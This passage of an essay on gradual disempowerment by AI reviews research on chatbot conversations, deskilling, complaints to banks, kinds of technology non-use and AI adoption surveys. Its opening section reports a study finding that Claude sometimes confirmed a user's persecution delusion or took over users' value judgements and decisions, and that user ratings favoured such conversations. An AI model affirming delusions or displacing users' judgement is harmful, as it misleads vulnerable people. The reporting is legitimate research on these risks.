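Conversation logs give a different view because they record what people ask AI to decide for them. *Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, covers about 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, while Douglas and Duvenaud also co-wrote the original paper on gradual disempowerment.

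Situational disempowerment covers distorted beliefs, inauthentic value judgements, and actions that do not fit a person's values. Conversation logs rarely show someone's real values, so the team mostly measured potential, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could have these effects. Claude Opus 4.5 rated this potential in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. Its ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, a fairly generous test on a four-level scale.

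Severe cases were rare. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a user's delusion of persecution. The figure was 1 in 2,100 for value judgements, as when users relied on Claude to tell them who was right and wrong, and 1 in 6,000 for actions, as when they had it make many of their decisions. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each type. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

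A smaller number of conversations showed signs that the harm had happened. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, then came back to say the words were not their own. The team found signs of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent of conversations and of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret a message do not always tell the chatbot.

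The team also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average where users had acted on Claude's words or judgements and showed signs of regret, but users who had come to believe something false still rated their conversations highly. People who rate chatbot conversations are not typical users, but that alone seems unlikely to make them favour these conversations.

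These users actively asked Claude what to say and whether they were in the right, and Anthropic describes them as voluntarily giving up their agency. In one sense they shaped AI to their own ends, since they wanted reassurance or a script and got it. Users can also influence the product through their ratings, if a company trains its models on them, but here those ratings would favour chatbots that give less weight to people's long-term interests. The team tested one of the preference models that Anthropic uses in training, which score possible answers by how much people would like them. On 360 prompts designed to lead a chatbot to take over a user's judgement, picking the answers this model scored highest did not make this behaviour much more or less common.

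The rarity of severe cases offers little reassurance about institutions, because the definition of disempowerment leaves them out. The paper says that even a prisoner who understands the situation and acts on his or her own values can be empowered in this sense. By the same measure, a clerk who loses her job to AI and sees clearly what has happened is not disempowered. The team accepts that gradual disempowerment could occur with or without much of what it measured.

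### Losing the skill

People who rely on AI may also become less able to act without it. This doesn't necessarily reduce their influence. As *Who's in Charge?* points out, someone who has GPS can forget how to navigate by the stars without being disempowered. But people lose influence if they lose a skill that an employer needed, or that they needed to notice when AI was wrong.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments that tested for such losses in 1,222 Americans. Participants solved fraction problems or answered reading questions. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, then lost it without warning before the last three problems. In the fraction experiments, GPT-5 had already been given the right answers.

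In the first experiment, people who had had access to AI solved 57 per cent of those problems, compared with 74 per cent for the others. That gap is probably too large, because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and a weak mathematician with AI could pass that test by asking GPT-5. This rule and a simple attention check removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone but only 6 of the 191 who had AI. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues instead excluded people based on a short test that everyone took beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71 per cent against 77. In the reading experiment it was 76 against 89.

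People who had used AI also skipped more problems afterwards, though in the second experiment the difference could have been due to chance. The losses were concentrated among the 61 per cent of AI users in that experiment who said they had mainly asked for answers. Those who asked for hints did about as well as people without AI. But people chose how to use the AI, so the less motivated may have asked for more answers.

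These experiments are good evidence that 10 to 15 minutes of AI help can make people do worse on a test immediately afterwards, but weak evidence of lasting skill loss. Participants' pay did not depend on correct answers. They may have missed some practice or lost patience, and a night's sleep might reverse either effect. Liu and colleagues present the results as evidence for gradual disempowerment at the level of the mind, but say they do not know whether the effects last for hours or days, or build up with daily use.

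Evidence over longer periods is harder to interpret. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study of doctors at several centres who perform colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of examinations. After it was introduced, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it. This fall would matter a great deal if AI caused it, but the study only compared two periods, and other things may have changed between them. The paper concludes that recent experiments do not establish durable skill loss either. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, while those who had not asked solved 3.86, but the people who asked may have been weaker to begin with.

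Dependence on AI can also be reduced without taking AI away. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier and Schwabe (2026) gave some of their 704 participants feedback explaining what letting AI answer would mean for them. The feedback roughly halved the odds that participants took answers from AI, and those who received it did better on a later test without AI. Liu and colleagues doubt that such measures can help more than marginally, because people are always tempted to let AI do the work. A household might adopt them anyway, but a company that judged its chatbot by thumbs-up ratings would have less reason to build them in.

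### Real gains against institutions

There is also good evidence that AI helps people get more from powerful organisations. *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) analysed 1,134,512 complaints about financial firms that Americans made to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau between 2015 and March 2024. After ChatGPT appeared, the share that a detection program judged almost certainly AI-written rose from near zero to 9.8 per cent. Firms granted some form of relief, such as money or a correction, for 49.3 per cent of these complaints, compared with 39.9 per cent of complaints that people had probably written themselves.

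People who use AI might have done better anyway, so Shin and colleagues used differences between neighbourhoods in internet access and in how many residents speak another language at home. These differences predict who uses AI and had no detectable link with relief before ChatGPT, and Shin and colleagues argue that they affect a firm's decision only through AI use. They estimate that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points. People who would otherwise have been less likely to get relief were more likely to use AI. In three experiments with 1,010 people acting as complaint handlers, participants were also more willing to offer compensation when ChatGPT had polished a complaint without changing its facts.

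This is a measurable gain in what people can do, not just a feeling, because the banks paid. It went largely to people who are usually at a disadvantage. Some of the 51 chatbot users described similar gains at work. Charmaine, in Singapore, credited AI with higher pay and with making male colleagues take her more seriously.

These gains may not last. Handlers responded to how a complaint was written, and if every complaint becomes fluent, fluency will no longer make any of them stand out. Firms could also use AI to answer complaints, and the data do not show how firms adapted. The complainants also relied on a public regulator that collects complaints and publishes how firms respond, so AI helped them use a power that politics had already given them.

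A defender of users could reply that political change can start with individual users. In *Unanswered Questions in Audience Research*, fourteen years after he attacked the idea of the powerful audience, Morley still thought that researchers had romanticised viewers. But he asked critics where they supposed political change came from, if not from many small changes of attitude in everyday life. Koh, having learned to question his son's clinicians, might join other parents and demand a better service. He would then have some say over the institution as well as being able to navigate it, but he would need a parents' group as well as a chatbot to get there.

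### One household, on its own terms

A hypothetical family that does everything right shows how these gains and losses combine. The mother runs payroll at a furniture company, the father teaches at a secondary school, and their daughter is 13. Their AI assistant does the shopping within a weekly budget and avoids a clothing company whose labour practices they dislike. It helps their daughter with homework only after she has tried each problem herself. Every morning it summarises the news from five papers the parents chose, including one they usually disagree with. It obeys all their rules, and its maker never changes it.

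At first, the family's explicit influence grows. The assistant checks every brand, so they no longer break their boycott by accidentally buying one the company owns. They hear about the council's plan to close the library early enough to object, and they send a letter good enough to get a proper answer. If every family in town does the same, the council may have AI sort the letters, and each letter will count for less, but the family will be no worse off than before.

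The family does, however, lose some of its implicit influence. Part of that influence comes from ordinary shopping, and Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70 per cent of the American economy. The family still sets its budget and decides what to boycott, but the assistant now makes the small choices, such as which cheese to try, so sellers have to appeal to the assistant instead. The newspapers lose the family's visits, and perhaps its subscription, so they have less reason to write for readers like them.

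The daughter and her classmates with similar tutors learn well. The father's school may then need fewer teachers, and a teachers' strike would disrupt fewer lessons. His family's use of AI makes almost no difference to this, but the combined use of several hundred families might. The mother's job depends on her employer, whatever families do at home.

Nobody in this family is disempowered as *Who's in Charge?* uses the term. They understand their situation, judge for themselves, act on their values and correctly feel capable. But if both parents lose their jobs, they will have hardly any money to withhold from the clothing company. If the government paid them an income from the taxes on AI that Tom Davidson suggests, they could keep boycotting and subscribing, but the government would no longer need their work.

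## Kinds of non-use and what refusal protects

The mother in that family could lose her payroll job however sensibly she used AI at home, so she might decide not to use it at all. Many people already don't use AI, and according to the argument from users, their refusal could slow disempowerment or stop it partway. But a survey that records only who uses AI groups a woman who objects to chatbots on principle with a man who has never heard of them, though only the woman is refusing.

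### Four groups of non-users

Non-use means not using a technology, whether by choice or not, and whether or not the person used it before. Sally Wyatt drew these distinctions while studying the early internet, when policymakers assumed that people who were offline lacked access and would go online once they got it. *They came, they surfed, they went back to the beach* (Wyatt 2000) objected that millions of Americans had tried the internet and left. A member of the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, called a colleague of Wyatt's "completely bonkers" for mentioning these people.

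Wyatt sorted non-users by whether they had ever been online and whether they had chosen to be offline. Later work, including Wyatt's chapter *Non-Users Also Matter* (2003), gave the four groups names:

| | Never used it | Stopped using it |
|---|---|---|
| By choice | Resisters | Rejecters |
| Not by choice | The excluded | The expelled |

A novelist who has never used a chatbot because she objects to how companies train them is a resister. A lawyer who tried one and gave it up after finding that it had invented cases is a rejecter. A pensioner who wants to use one but does not know how to start is one of the excluded. A student who loses her university account when she graduates, and cannot afford her own, is one of the expelled.

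It is often hard to tell whether non-use is chosen or forced. Wyatt listed cost among both the voluntary and the involuntary reasons for leaving the internet. Someone who cancels a chatbot subscription may have decided that it isn't worth the price, or may be unable to afford it.

The grid also has no category for people who use a technology against their will. *Why study technology non-use?*, by Baumer, Ames and colleagues, mentions the "lagging resister", who wants to stop using something but does not. An adoption survey would count this person as a user.

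### Six ways of not using something

Satchell and Dourish (2009), in *Beyond The User*, looked at how people do without a technology as well as why. They offered a tentative list of six forms of non-use:

- Lagging adoption: people have not taken up the technology yet, but will.
- Active resistance: people make an effort to refuse it, perhaps to protect their privacy or for political reasons.
- Disenchantment: people use it reluctantly or only in part, and miss the way things were.
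- Disenfranchisement: poverty, disability, location or the design of the technology keeps people out.
- Displacement: people get the use of it at second hand, as when one villager owns a telephone and relays messages for the rest.
- Disinterest: the technology has nothing to do with anything they care about.

Satchell and Dourish complained that designers noticed only lagging adoption, and so saw every non-user as someone who would eventually become a user. If the designers were right, non-use could slow disempowerment but could not limit its extent or prevent it.

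Satchell and Dourish also warn against assuming that people who resist a technology object to the technology itself. They follow the historian E. P. Thompson, who argued that the Luddites' real target was the free market, which was sweeping away the old ways of setting prices. The Luddites were English textile workers who broke looms in the early nineteenth century, and they are usually cited as people who hated technology. Similarly, a nurse who resists an AI triage system may be objecting to the hospital's wish to employ fewer nurses rather than to AI.

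### Which kinds could limit disempowerment

Some non-use is a form of disempowerment. If a benefits office answers questions only through a chatbot, a claimant who cannot use one loses some of her ability to deal with the state. She has not withheld anything from the office, and the office has no reason to change.

Exclusion can still slow the replacement of workers. A clinic that cannot afford AI continues to need its receptionists, and they keep whatever influence that gives them. But this lasts only until the price falls, and nobody in the clinic can choose to prolong it.

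Resisters and rejecters support the argument better, because a lower price or an easier product would not necessarily change their minds. Disinterest may also last, but only while AI remains useless to the person. The disenchanted count as adopters, though they may be slower to delegate decisions. Displaced users are hardly refusing at all, since they use AI through someone else, as when a man's niece asks ChatGPT questions for him.

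Refusal also carries little weight unless it comes from people whose work institutions need, such as loan officers, nurses or tax inspectors.

### Why people do not use AI

*Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,906 Italian-speaking adults conducted between May and August 2025. Of these, 373 had not used a chatbot in the previous 12 months. Among these non-users, 151 (40.5 per cent) did not know that chatbots existed or how to use them, and the other 222 (59.5 per cent) preferred not to use them or saw no point.

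Savoldi and colleagues also asked non-users what would change their minds. In the group that lacked knowledge or skill, 70.2 per cent wanted help understanding and using chatbots. Only 12.6 per cent of that group had no interest in ever using one, compared with 31.9 per cent of the deliberate non-users. Both groups wanted guarantees about privacy and reliability.

Most people who had chosen not to use AI were therefore open to it on some terms. About 71 people, under 4 per cent of everyone surveyed, had chosen not to use chatbots and had no interest in starting. The share in Italy as a whole may be higher, because people volunteered for the survey after seeing it online or in the press, and those who avoid chatbots may have been less inclined to take part. Graduates made up 69 per cent of the sample but about 15 per cent of the population.

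The non-users were also older, with two-fifths aged 65 or over, compared with about one-sixth of users. Most people of that age have presumably retired, so they can refuse to be customers of AI companies but have no labour to withhold from employers.

Scientists who write their own software are a better test, because universities do need their work. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) covered 868 of them, nearly all at American universities, in July and August 2025. Those who had never tried AI for programming, or did not use it regularly, could explain why in their own words, and 210 did. Two researchers sorted the answers by theme, and an answer could fall under more than one.

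Ethical objections and the wish to be self-reliant were the most common reasons, with 45 mentions each. Of the ethical objections, 25 concerned the environment, while others expressed distrust of AI companies or called model training theft. Those who wanted to be self-reliant feared that AI would keep them from becoming good programmers. "I prefer to understand the code I am writing," one wrote. The next most common reasons were having too little programming to do (42), finding that AI saved no time (41) and finding that it made mistakes (40). Only 19 mentioned being unfamiliar with the tools, and only one mentioned cost or access.

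Nearly all of these scientists were therefore resisters or rejecters, but some may later adopt the tools. Better tools would resolve complaints about the speed and accuracy of those available in mid-2025, but they would not satisfy the wish to be self-reliant, since a programmer who wants to learn has more to lose from a tool that always gets the code right.

Ethical objections ought to last as well, though some weigh the harm against the benefit. One scientist wrote that the environmental and social harm "isn't worth the small amount of time they would save me". If AI saved that scientist half of every working week, the same objection would be much harder to maintain. O'Brien and colleagues recruited these 210 people mostly through mailing lists and online groups, so they are not typical of scientists in general.

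### The farmers who gave up the telephone

Economists usually draw the spread of a technology as a curve that rises and then flattens. The American farm telephone is an exception. Farmers took to it early, and in 1920 a farm was more likely to have a telephone than the average American home. Then they began to give it up. According to Fischer (1987), in *Technology's Retreat*, a million fewer farms had telephones in 1940 than in 1920, and at least a third of the farm homes that had once had one no longer did. Census figures in USDA's *Telephone-Farms Reporting, by Divisions and States* show the fall and the recovery:

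| Year | Share of US farms with a telephone |
|---|---|
| 1920 | 38.7% |
| 1930 | 34.0% |
| 1940 | 25.0% |
| 1945 | 31.8% |
| 1950 | 38.2% |
| 1954 | 48.8% |
| 1959 | 65.0% |

In Nebraska, the share fell from 76.4 per cent in 1920 to 43.2 per cent in 1940. The telephone kept spreading elsewhere. Reed (2000), in a review of Fischer's later book *America Calling*, notes that most middle-class American families had one by 1940.

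It is hard to tell how many of these farmers were rejecters and how many were expelled. *Tin Cans Strung Across The Cornfield* (Indiana Magazine of History staff, 2013) describes how many had built their own small telephone systems, some connecting only two houses. These systems aged badly, and researchers at the University of Michigan report that by the 1930s much of the rural network was falling apart in the wake of the Depression.

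Families also had other things to spend money on. Telephone companies noticed in the 1920s that more Americans were buying cars than telephones, and changed their advertising. A family that gave up its telephone but kept its car chose not to have a telephone, unlike a family whose line nobody would repair.

The decline in farm telephones did not last, whatever its causes. In 1949 Congress let the Rural Electrification Administration (REA), the federal agency that had brought power lines to farms, support rural telephone lines as well. Living History Farm's *Farming in the 70s to Today* credits this with the recovery, but census figures suggest that the recovery had started earlier. The share of farms with a telephone was already rising by 1945, and by 1950 it had almost returned to its 1920 level. By 1975 farm households were more likely to have a telephone than urban ones.

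Farmers abandoned the telephone in large numbers for 20 years, which counts against the idea that adoption of a useful technology only ever goes up. But their absence did little to hold up the rest of the country, which kept building the network that the farmers later rejoined.

Farmers resisted electricity more openly. *Resisting Development, Reinventing Modernity* (Kline 2002) describes a couple in Monroe County, Wisconsin, who found that the local electric co-operative had put up poles on their land without permission. The husband chopped them down and parked the family car on the fallen wires. His wife sat in the car with a shotgun while he finished the ploughing. In Illinois, farmers who could afford electricity refused to join a co-operative that insisted on two sockets in the kitchen and one in every other room.

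The share of American farms with electricity rose from 13 per cent in 1930 to 93 per cent in 1954. Kline argues that the resistance mattered because it influenced what farmers used electricity for. New customers bought radios and irons, but only about half bought washing machines or refrigerators, and most ignored the electrical farm equipment that the REA wanted to sell them. This is another case of domestication, in which farmers adopted electricity on something closer to their own terms.

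### People who left the internet

Wyatt's main evidence came from James Katz and Philip Aspden, who ran two telephone surveys of Americans. In October 1995, current and former internet users each made up about 8 per cent of the sample. By November 1996, current users had risen to 19 per cent and former users to 11 per cent. Teenagers were more likely to stop using the internet than adults over 20. Older people complained of cost and difficulty, while younger people lost access or interest.

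Wyatt thought that the drop-outs might all come back eventually, or that the internet might boom and then collapse, as citizens' band radio had. It was too early to know. The Pew Research Center (2003) found that drop-outs made up a slightly larger share of non-users than the 13 per cent it had counted in 2000. Many had recently had trouble with their computer or connection, and a disproportionate number had low incomes, so quite a few were probably "expelled" rather than "rejecters".

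Most of the 1990s drop-outs seem to have gone back online. In 2017, former users made up 27 per cent of American non-users, according to *Are Internet non-users a volunteer underclass?*. About one American in ten was offline by then, so former users were roughly 3 per cent of the population, down from 11 per cent in 1996. The surveys did not follow the same individuals, so their return is an inference, but it would be strange if new drop-outs had replaced old ones who stayed away.

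The same essay suggests that people returned because the internet, a "handy toy" twenty years earlier, had become something Americans needed for almost everything by 2017. Someone who left in 1996 could still use the bank, the library and the post. As more people went online, those alternatives got worse, so staying offline became harder each year, even for someone whose opinion of the internet had not changed.

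Baumer and colleagues describe research by Rivka Ribak and Michele Rosenthal on people who refused to own smartphones because they disliked constant availability, distraction and surveillance. These people regarded their refusal as temporary and expected to give in.

### The Amish

The Old Order Amish, a Protestant community, have held out longer than any of these groups. The telephone reached Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, where many of them live, in the late 1870s. By 1910 it had helped split their church, according to Invention & Technology's *Shunning The Telephone*. Almost a century later, Kline wrote that the Amish of Pennsylvania still refused to own telephones or cars.

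Lindsay Ems, whose fieldwork Baumer and colleagues summarise, found that the Amish evaluate each new technology carefully. What matters is often who owns a thing and where it is, so many Amish will ride in a neighbour's car or use a telephone in a shed that several families share. In Satchell and Dourish's terms, they combine active resistance with displacement.

Their refusal depends on conditions that few other people have. Each church district sets its own rules, and members can shun a baptised adult who breaks them. The threat of shunning discourages members from giving in, and living under the same rules makes refusing easier. A man without a car is at little disadvantage when his neighbours, customers and cousins have no cars either, and when church and school are within reach of a buggy.

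Land also matters, because families who farm near one another can earn a living without an employer who expects them to drive to work or answer a telephone. As farmland has become scarce and expensive, many Amish men have moved into workshops and building trades, where customers expect to reach them by phone. Churches have had to relax some rules and argue about others.

The Amish also need a government that lets them live this way. In 1965 Congress exempted self-employed Amish from Social Security, the federal pension system, because they objected to it on religious grounds. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not force Amish parents to send their children to school after the eighth grade.

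Amish refusal has protected, among other things, the community's need for its own members' work. A family that wants a barn without hiring cranes needs neighbours to raise it. But there are only about 400,000 Amish, little more than one American in a thousand, and the car industry did not need them as customers. Their refusal kept cars out of their own lives but did not make the country any less dependent on cars.

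### Affected by other people's AI

Wyatt knew non-use from experience, having a driving licence but never having owned a car. Cars still polluted the air Wyatt breathed and slowed the buses, and Wyatt could live only where there was public transport. Satchell and Dourish give a cultural example, a British music programme of the 1990s that showed facts about each song using icons, a moving cursor and the sound of a double click. Viewers who had never used a computer had to learn what these meant.

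Indirect exposure to AI is the same condition. Three imaginary cases show how much of it a refuser can avoid.

Suppose a translator at a small agency refuses to use AI, and her employer respects this. She translates 2,500 words a day, and the agency charges 10 cents a word, so she brings in $250. Rival agencies use AI to translate, pay one person to check the results and charge 3 cents a word. If her agency matched that price, she would bring in $75 a day, which would not cover her wages. She is as good a translator as ever, and may be better than colleagues who now only check the AI's work. But her job depended on customers having no cheaper way to get a decent translation, and AI has given them one.

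Her refusal might help her for a while. If other translators lose their skills, someone will still have to catch the AI's errors, and she can. But the rivals need one checker where they used to need several translators, so this can save only a few people like her. A law requiring human translators in court would help her more, and it would help translators who love AI just as much.

Suppose that a village of 800 people refuses AI together. Its school keeps its teachers, its surgery keeps its receptionist, and its shops keep a bookkeeper. Within the village, people still need each other's work, so each of them still has some influence over the others, as people in Amish communities do.

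The village also has to trade, selling cheese and timber to buy diesel, medicine and spare parts. If AI-run farms halve the price of cheese, the villagers must sell twice as much to buy the same medicine. But AI may make medicine cheaper too, and city people may pay extra for handmade cheese, so the villagers could still live rather well.

The villagers could still lose influence outside the village. If the regional government came to get most of its revenue from data centres, it would still decide whether to mend the village's road and keep its school open, but it would hardly notice if the villagers stopped paying taxes or went on strike. This would be relative disempowerment, and it would become absolute if the government, or a company that wanted the land, decided to move them.

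The last case is a man of 58 who has never used a chatbot and applies for a job as a warehouse supervisor. The employer receives 400 applications, and its software picks 20 for a manager to read. He writes his own letter, while many other applicants use AI to improve theirs. He does not get an interview and never learns why. He then claims unemployment benefit, and a program at the benefits office flags his claim as suspicious. The payments stop for six weeks while someone investigates.

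He could escape the software only by not applying for jobs or benefits, and if he withdrew his claim in protest, the office would save money. He is also worse off than the villagers who had a neighbour with a telephone, because they benefited from a technology they did not own, while he is subject to the software's decisions.

A right to have a person decide his case would help the claimant, because it would bind the office whether or not he uses AI. European data protection law gives people this right in some cases. People win such rights through politics, not through individual refusal.

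### When refusal reaches other people

Refusal protected something in most of these cases. The translator kept her skill, which matters if AI use weakens people's abilities, as some experiments suggest. The villagers kept their habits and their need for one another. But refusal could not make customers need the translator or the government need the villagers.

The American farmers who fought the power lines did affect whether their neighbours got electricity. In 1938 the head of the REA, John Carmody, complained that many people who refused to allow poles on their land were "denying their neighbours electricity". The farmers had this power because the line had to cross their fields, and it lasted only until the engineers found another route or the farmers gave in.

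A worker's refusal has the same kind of force when an employer cannot get the work done without her. AI threatens to remove this implicit influence. People who refuse AI individually can keep their habits and skills, but they cannot keep others dependent on their labour. That requires many of the workers an institution depends on to refuse at the same time, or a rule that stops the institution from replacing them.

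## Slow, shallow and uneven uptake

Refusing to use AI keeps institutions dependent on people only if many people refuse, so the argument from users depends on how many people do without it. In late 2025, American surveys put adoption at 18, 41 or 78 per cent, depending on the question asked, and each figure was reasonable for its question.

None of these surveys measured delegation, and few measured depth of use, which is how much of a person's or firm's work involves AI after adoption. A law firm where everyone consults a chatbot all day but a partner approves every letter has high adoption and deep use without any delegation.

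### A hundred imaginary firms

Imagine an economy of 100 firms, of which 90 have 10 workers each and ten have 60 each. If nine small firms and five large ones adopt AI, the adoption rate is 14 per cent of firms. But those 14 firms employ 390 of the economy's 1,500 workers, so 26 per cent of workers work for a firm that has adopted AI.

Many people at these firms may never use AI. If a third of the staff use it, that is 130 people, or 8.7 per cent of all workers. If each of them uses it for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week, together they use it for 195 of the 60,000 hours worked across the economy each week, or 0.3 per cent.

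The highest of these figures is 80 times the lowest, though none is mistaken. They would be the same whether the 14 firms let AI choose whom to hire or only used it to check spelling.

### What American firms report

The US Census Bureau asks businesses about AI every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Each round goes to 200,000 of the 1.2 million businesses in the sample, and in late 2025 about 20,000 replied. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that in September 2023, 3.7 per cent said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. By late 2025 the figure was about 10 per cent.

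That wording left out simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). On 17 November 2025 the bureau began asking instead about AI in "any of its business functions", and the share jumped to about 17 per cent, mostly because the question had changed.

The share then rose to 24.6 per cent in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tabulates the bureau's results. Later that month the bureau changed the question again, because an executive order had renamed artificial intelligence. The bureau now asks businesses whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly AI. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, wondered whether the new name would affect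 the answers. It seems to have made little difference, since the next two results were 24.2 and 25.0 per cent.

Uptake varies a lot by firm size and industry. Willison calculated that, averaged over the six surveys to early October, 40.7 per cent of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 21.1 per cent of firms with five to nine. In May 2026 the share was 39.7 per cent in the information industry, which includes software and publishing, 33.9 per cent in finance and insurance, and about 14 per cent in retail. In late 2025, 10 or 11 per cent of respondents said they did not know whether their business used AI, so a figure of 25 per cent does not mean that the other 75 per cent do without it.

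*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, draws on a longer set of questions that the bureau asked businesses between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that 18 per cent of firms used AI and that these firms employed 32 per cent of workers. American employment is concentrated in large firms, and the 0.9 per cent of firms with at least 250 staff employ 56 per cent of workers.

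*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares the Census series with two other surveys from November 2025. In one, 41 per cent of workers said they used generative AI for work. In the other, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, senior managers reported whether their firms used AI, and the firms that did employed 78 per cent of the workforce.

The Atlanta survey's focus on large employers explains only part of the gap between its figure of 78 per cent and the Census figure of 18 per cent. Allen attributes much of the gap to this focus, but weighting the Census figure by employment raises it only to 32 per cent. The remaining 46 points probably come from differences in who answers and what they think is worth mentioning. Allen suggests that businesses may still take the Census question to be about substantial use, and that managers may feel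 pressure to say they use AI.

Another estimate uses payments instead of survey answers. Ramp, a company that handles business spending, tracks what share of its customers pay for an AI product each month. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half did so in September 2026. Ramp's customers are not representative of American businesses, but payment records avoid the problem of survey respondents exaggerating their use. The count leaves out free tools and AI built into other software.

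| Share | Group | Test for using AI | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | US firms | Any business function, last two weeks | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 |
| 32% | US workers, by employer | Same as above | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 |
| 41% | US workers | Generative AI for work | Nov 2025 |
| 12% | US workers | Generative AI for work, daily in the last week | Nov 2025 |
| 78% | US workers, by employer | Senior manager says the firm uses AI | Nov 2025 |
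| 56% | Ramp's US customers | Paid for an AI product that month | Sept 2026 |

### Britain, other countries and the home

The share of British businesses using AI rose from 16 to 32 per cent in a year, according to *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026). The figures come from *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026), a telephone survey of 3,503 businesses conducted between January and April. Only 14 per cent called AI highly important or critical.

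In the earlier survey, 5 per cent of businesses intended to adopt AI and 80 per cent neither used it nor planned to, according to Technopolis Group, a consultancy that worked on the survey. If every business with a plan had carried it out, the share using AI would have reached 21 per cent. So roughly another 11 per cent of businesses took up AI within about a year of having no plans to, though some of these may have been new. Many businesses that seemed to have chosen not to use AI were late adopters. American firms' predictions were more accurate. In the winter of 2025–26, 22 per cent expected to be using AI within six months, and 21.8 per cent were using it in late July.

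The ONS, the UK's national statistics office, found in a separate survey that AI use among firms with 10 or more staff rose from about 12 per cent in September 2023 to about 35 per cent in June 2026. It also found that employees were ahead of their employers, with 55 per cent saying they used AI for work or education. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found something similar in America, where employees used AI for their work in 23 per cent of firms, but only 18 per cent reported using it in a business function.

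In many workplaces, staff took up AI before management did. This is a problem for the argument from users, which relies on staff and households to hold AI back. Some staff may have felt they had little choice, whether or not their employer told them to use it.

Among businesses that reported obstacles to adopting AI, the ONS found that lack of expertise was the most common. Many mentioned cost, and fewer mentioned their employees' concerns. Of firms with 10 or more staff, 41 per cent reported no obstacle. Firms that delay because they lack expertise or money are more like people excluded from a technology than people who resist it.

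People use AI more at home than at work. In November 2025, half of Americans used generative AI outside their jobs, about 10 percentage points more than a year earlier. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) studied the browsing records of more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. Richer and younger households took up ChatGPT faster, and the gap between them and other households widened.

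Blank and colleagues also estimated how ChatGPT changed households' use of time. They compared households whose browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, suggested that a chatbot would be more or less useful to them. Those who took it up spent no less time on productive tasks such as job hunting and study, but much more on leisure browsing. The most likely explanation is that they got more done in the same time. They also spent less time on search engines and news sites, as they would if a chatbot were summarising the news for them. The records cover only home computers, so they miss phone use.

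Worldwide figures are rougher. *AI adoption in 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich (2026), cites a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten of 1,719 respondents in 97 countries said their organisations regularly used AI. More than a third worked for organisations with revenues above a billion dollars, so the result reflects large companies more than organisations worldwide. ONS cites research that found 43 per cent of workers in America using generative AI for their jobs in early 2026 and about 36 per cent in Britain, with lower rates in France, Germany and Italy.

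### Wide but shallow

Most firms that use AI use it for only a few purposes. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* covers 15 business functions, and 57 per cent of adopting firms used AI in three or fewer. The most common functions were sales and marketing, strategy, and information technology. Where staff used AI, they mainly used it to write text, analyse documents and look things up, and 65 per cent of firms used it for three or fewer kinds of task.

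Of the British firms with 10 or more staff that use AI, only 10 per cent told the ONS that they use it extensively. In 15 per cent of them, more than half the staff use it in their daily work. The average adopter used 1.4 kinds of AI technology in 2023 and 1.6 in 2026. The number of kinds is a poor measure of depth, since a firm that ran entirely on one language model would score 1, but the other figures also suggest that use is shallow.

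Senior managers are light users too. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69 per cent of firms used AI and that more than two-thirds of the managers used it themselves in a typical week, but for an average of only 1.5 hours. (The imaginary firms borrow this figure for all their staff.)

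More than 90 per cent of these managers said that AI had not changed the number of people they employed over the previous three years. Answers to the Census Bureau were similar, with 95.7 per cent reporting no change over six months and the rest divided almost evenly between growth and cuts. But the managers, who make the hiring decisions, expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 per cent over the next three years, which Yotzov and colleagues translate into about 1.75 million jobs in the four countries. American employees expected AI to increase employment by 0.5 per cent.

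*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that employment fell more often at firms that used AI in many functions or had spent money reorganising around it. After accounting for those factors, it found no such link with the number of tasks staff used AI for. These are correlations, and firms that were cutting staff anyway may have turned to AI to cover the gaps. But they suggest that widespread chatbot use among staff is a poor guide to whether a firm still needs them.

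### Forty years of electric motors

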